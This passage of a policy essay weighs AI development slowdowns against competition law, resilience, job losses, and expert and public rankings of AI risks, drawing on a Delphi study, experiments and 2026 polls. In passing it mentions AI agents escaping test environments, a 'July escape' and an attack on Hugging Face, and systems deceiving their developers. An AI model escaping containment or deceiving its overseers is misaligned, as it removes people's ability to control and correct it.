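A joint slowdown could strengthen or weaken the leading companies, depending on whether it also applies to their followers. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a follower, and a limit halves the leader's speed. If the limit doesn't apply to the follower, the leader makes six months' progress in a year while the follower makes twelve, and they end the year level. If the limit applies to both, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present position instead of six months. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American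 Conservative*, treats a slowdown as a benefit to the leaders and predicts that Anthropic would gain massively. That is likely if the limit also applies to followers, but wrong if it doesn't.

Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserved the leaders' advantage would have to hold back the followers too, which should worry a competition regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

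### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose any restriction on access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare licences and bans on open models to policies against the spread of nuclear weapons. They think such limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge spreads and the cost of building a given capability falls. They also think the limits would leave society relying on a few suppliers, so one flaw or bad decision could affect everyone at once. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a government can pay to repair insecure software and protect hospitals against attacks, regardless of who built the AI used to attack them.

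Resilience spreads power instead of concentrating it, and it helps against both misaligned systems and criminals. But it only works for failures that leave something to recover. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little damage, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can absorb accidents and learn from them. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same goals would be harder to survive. The July attack can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about the next incident. Slowing down and building resilience can also support each other, as when Anthropic delayed Mythos so that vulnerable software could be repaired first.

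The other reply to these critics is that competition is itself dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. AI companies have shown signs of similar pressure. According to Cravath (2026), Anthropic stopped promising in February 2026 to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That decision benefited its rivals' customers in the way competition usually does, because it made Anthropic harder to beat.

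But competition doesn't always favour careless companies. Uber gave up its self-driving unit two years after the fatal crash. OpenAI slowed its work after the July escape without waiting for its rivals, which supports Kanter's view that companies can act alone, at least briefly. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and other companies then copy that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example like this, which makes others race too.

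Companies that *use* AI also compete with each other, and a slowdown among developers would barely affect that competition. Insurers that replace their claims clerks because their competitors do would feel the same pressure if the next model arrived six months later. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the removal of human judgement is mostly about competition among companies that use AI. Rules that require human oversight in insurance or banking would address it more directly than any pact between Anthropic and OpenAI.

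### When more time helps workers

Amodei mentions economic disruption among the risks of AI and says pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. Workers could also use that time. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, AI will reduce it to 500 jobs, and 8% of the workers leave each year to retire or do something else. Employers stop hiring and, at the end, dismiss any workers beyond the remaining 500 jobs.

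| Time over which the jobs disappear | Workers who leave by themselves | Workers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 154 | 346 |
| 6 years | 394 | 106 |

The slower change cuts dismissals by more than two thirds, although the same number of jobs disappear. It also harms young people, who cannot enter the occupation for six years. Those shut out would probably not appear in any count of layoffs.

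A limit on new models gives workers more time only if the models' abilities determine how fast jobs disappear. In most occupations they don't yet, because workers use AI for only a small part of their tasks and employers are still finding out what existing models can do. A two-year slowdown at the frontier might therefore give alignment researchers two more years but delay clerks' job losses by only a few months. It would help workers much more if, as in Korinek and Suh's model, wages didn't collapse until machines could do the last remaining tasks. Delaying models with those abilities would then delay the collapse, and people would keep their bargaining power for longer.

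The benefit of the extra time also depends on what people do with it. Researchers have plenty of experiments to run on current models. But if a government spends the two years arguing about whether job loss is real, the slowdown will only postpone job losses for its workers.

The burden of a slowdown would fall on people who have no say in the companies' decisions. Subscribers would wait for better models, and start-ups might find their market frozen. Some patients would wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, doesn't play down this harm. China's government might also bear some of the burden, or refuse to. *China Daily*, quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, called the plan a "club" that drafted its rules before announcing the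 guest list. But the leading companies could save part of what they spend on racing one another. To share the burden, a government could require them to spend those savings on safety research or lower their prices.

### Cooperation without a cartel

AI companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, shared information and pooled resources among the kinds of coordination that could reduce catastrophic risks. These kinds of coordination pose different risks to competition.

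| What rivals do together | Example | Danger for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | They explain how agents escaped a test environment | Low |
| Agree on tests | Every model must pass the same escape test before release | Moderate, if small companies can't afford the test |
| Agree on pace | Nobody trains a model above a certain size before 2028 | High |

The first kind has a precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq considers this a useful model for reports of AI incidents, but doubts that it covers agreements about pace or release dates. Sharing shouldn't be limited to the largest firms, because a start-up whose agents might escape in the same way needs the warning at least as much as Google does.

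For common tests, the agencies could issue the guidance that most of the Chamber's experts favour. *Lawfare* suggests that the agencies say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically. An outside evaluator could run the tests and tell the companies only whether a model passed, so rivals would not learn one another's plans. The evaluator would have to be independent of the companies, which is difficult when they pay for its work. *The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

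An agreement on pace needs either an exemption from competition law or a public authority. A narrow exemption could cover a named danger for a year at a time, be open to any developer that met the conditions, forbid discussion of prices and customers, and require a government official to attend meetings. The companies would still choose how much to slow down. It would be safer for competition if a regulator heard each company separately and set the limit, because the companies would then be following a rule rather than agreeing with each other. The regulator could also limit only the most advanced models, which would let other developers catch up but would also bring more of them close to developing dangerous capabilities.

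Amodei has moved closer to this. He had already called regulation the most effective way to pace development in his September essay, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would answer the subscribers' complaint about private agreements, since they accept that companies may ask for regulation. LeCun's objection would remain, because a regulator can also come to depend on the companies it regulates for information, staff and its idea of what counts as dangerous.

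## How experts and the public rank the two concerns, and whether they compete

Legislatures and foundations have limited time and money, so they have to decide which dangers to address first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of specialists gave the centralisation of power and AI that pursues its own goals almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Most Americans want their government to deal with both concerns. There is much less evidence on whether work on one detracts from work on the other.

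### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, members see one another's answers and reasons without names, so they can change their minds in response to an argument without being influenced by the reputation of the person who made it. The 272 members of this panel came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of those who named an employer, 45% were at universities and only nine worked for frontier AI companies. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three.

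Members rated only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. Members did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

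| Risk | Members with expertise | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (the AI race) | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 10% | 11% |

By average severity, the race tied for the highest score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation was just behind at 3.47. Misalignment and unemployment were outside the top five. With practical safeguards, however, unemployment and power centralisation were among the only five risks that still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

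The two-point difference between unemployment and misalignment in the last column means very little, because the estimates are imprecise and partly different people rated each risk. For example, the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without safeguards runs from 12% to 25%. When everyone on the panel chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

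The study counts economic change among the gravest risks from AI. It says the economic risks persist largely because of market structure, such as economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. It concludes that addressing them is more a job for competition policy, labour protection and government than for developers' safety teams.

### How the categories and the scale affect the ranking

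The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Misalignment has its own category, but "dangerous capabilities" also covers mass harm by misaligned systems. An expert who expects a misaligned system to attack a power grid could count that under either one. Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe of any risk, 21.5%, so misalignment might have ranked higher if its category had included all harm from misaligned systems.

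Besides the three economic categories in the table, the list has one for the devaluation of human effort. Gradual disempowerment has no category, and its nearest equivalent, the loss of human agency, is in a group about how people interact with computers. The panel rated unemployment and loss of agency separately, so its ratings don't show whether members thought one would lead to the other. The percentages also can't be added together, because the same disaster could appear under several headings.

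The severity scale creates a bigger problem, because the 11% for unemployment and the 9% for misalignment may describe events of very different sizes. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including financial loss and democratic norms, but not work. A 1% fall in American wages for a single year would be enough to pass the $100 billion threshold for the top level, which is also where the death of a million people falls. However, the scale describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", so some members may have had something much worse in mind. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent and that members may have imagined different routes to them.

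A Delphi study shows what informed people believe after hearing one another's reasons, and where they still disagree, but not whether they are right. Misalignment and power centralisation were among the risks this panel disagreed about most, because there are no past catastrophes to learn from. The panel's members may worry more than their colleagues, since they volunteered and rated their own specialities. Forecasters in tournaments have put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

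The panel also didn't rate how easy each risk would be to reduce, or how much that would cost. A funder would need to know both before deciding that an 18% risk deserved more money than a 9% one.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harm

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". (*Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it.) A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal similarly argued that fears of autonomous, misaligned AI had diverted time and attention from the more obvious ways people could misuse AI. Its writers accept that AI could help cause a catastrophe, but think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety.

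Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

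In the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. Participants in every group of the largest experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

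The second experiment suggested some distraction. The extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening stories about the future make people forget present dangers. But participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from following the news for three years. They could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with limited space on the front page has to choose. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. That wording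 fits the evidence better than *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### Whether talk of jobs distracts people from misalignment

Someone worried about misalignment could make the opposite complaint, that voters will hear so much about jobs that they ignore the danger of losing control. To test this directly, researchers would have to show people stories about layoffs and then ask them about misaligned AI. Two other experiments give some indirect evidence.

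In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers accept that extinction is a real danger, but they recommend campaigning on everyday harms because they expect public pressure over these harms to produce rules that reduce AI risks more generally.

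That might work, but they didn't test whether people who respond to a message about jobs end up caring more or less about misalignment. Public pressure also doesn't determine what a law contains. A campaign about children could end in an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that deceives its developers.

The other experiment suggests that worries about jobs are hard to shift. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which three groups read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. If a short text barely changes how people feel about jobs, it is unlikely to displace their other fears. But short experiments could also miss the effect of years of news about layoffs.

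### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Polls suggest that many people hold both worries. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by AP-NORC. About eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Only about half said it about promoting innovation, so respondents did distinguish between priorities. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took the survey, put job losses first, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humans.

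Fear of job losses from AI has grown. *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (TechRadar, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7% expected it to increase them (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). But *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who thought AI would speed up economic growth without adding jobs.

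Many Americans also connect job losses with power. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities in May thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. The two thirds who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use were especially likely to expect job losses. The worries may reinforce each other, but general distrust of institutions could also explain this pattern.

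Opinion on the risk of extinction has started to divide by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Support for control measures is still broad. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 84% of likely voters wanted Congress to make sure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The institute is an advocacy group, and asking people whether they agree with a reasonable-sounding statement tends to produce high agreement. In the same survey, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

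None of these polls shows which danger the public ranks higher. Comparing the percentages makes little sense because "fewer jobs" could mean a mild change, unlike "the end of humanity". People can also call an issue very important and never vote on it. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The escapes and resignations of 2026 may have since moved it up.

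### Money, researchers and legislative time

People can become more concerned about both dangers at once, but a funder with a fixed budget has to divide its money between them. If a foundation has $10 million a year and each researcher costs $200,000, it can support fifty people, and each one it hires to study wages is one fewer to study misalignment. But the total budget isn't always fixed. A trade union or labour ministry that would never have funded work on deceptive models might pay for research on wages, and that research would take nothing from AI safety. Establishing that the two fields compete for money would require finding out what each funder would otherwise have done.

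Some critics suggest that talk of extinction draws investment to the AI industry by making its products sound immensely powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, without either causing the other. Even if the talk did bring in investment, it would not follow that it drew attention away from present harms. More investment could even bring AI companies more scrutiny.

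The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

Britain's AI institute and the *International AI Safety Report* both dropped bias as a subject, but neither case shows safety work displacing work on jobs.

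Whether the two concerns compete for legislative time depends on how a parliament organises its work. A labour committee can discuss unemployment insurance while a technology committee discusses model testing, but the two bills may then compete for time in the full chamber. The bills may also face the same opponents. According to Birnbaum, AI billionaires such as the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Andreessen thinks that fears of mass unemployment and of extinction are both overblown. His opponents therefore have a reason to cooperate even if they disagree about which danger is worse.

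### Where the political camps agree and part

By September 2026, some of them were cooperating. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for strong restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes them and the other main camps.

| Camp | Main worries | What it wants |
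|---|---|---|
| Populist right, such as Bannon | Jobs, the power of technology companies, children and traditional values | Slower development, a national regulator, no AI technology for China |
| Sanders | Safety and corporate power | A pause until scientists set safety rules, a ban on superintelligence, a treaty with China |
| "Safetyists", such as Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction and loss of control | Safety research and regulation |
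| AI ethicists, such as Timnit Gebru | Bias, surveillance, exploited workers, concentrated power | Attention to present harms and accountability for them |
| Accelerationists and the "tech right" | Slow progress and, for the tech right, losing to China | Few or no restrictions |

The camps overlap most on outside oversight of AI companies. People who fear job loss, concentrated power or extinction can all want a public body to know what the companies are doing. They may also support the same restriction for unrelated reasons. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Enough local refusals would limit the computing power available for frontier models, which someone worried about misalignment might welcome. But if a developer built in another town instead, the refusal would satisfy the neighbours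 without making the AI any safer.

So far, these alliances are stronger at conferences than at street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues that the movement needs a broader base, describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", but the real slogans were more obscure.

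Bannon and Sanders disagree most clearly about China. Sanders wants a treaty because a pause in one country would leave others free to continue. Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI, which could slow Chinese developers but would make a treaty harder to negotiate. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China highly important.

They also differ over what to do for workers. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, says the proposals from sceptics on the right are sometimes vague, particularly on labour, because the subject is uncomfortable for Republicans. Their plans for children's access to chatbots and for data centres are clearer. A broad alliance could therefore pass laws that slow AI down without agreeing on how to support the workers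 it replaces.

Such an alliance would face its hardest test if safety research succeeded. Sanders's pause would end once scientists had set clear safety rules, and some AI systems might then meet them. People who had joined because they worried about misalignment could reasonably accept those systems. Meeting the rules would not give Theusch a reason to accept them, because a company is much more likely to replace him with a self-driving truck once the truck is safe.
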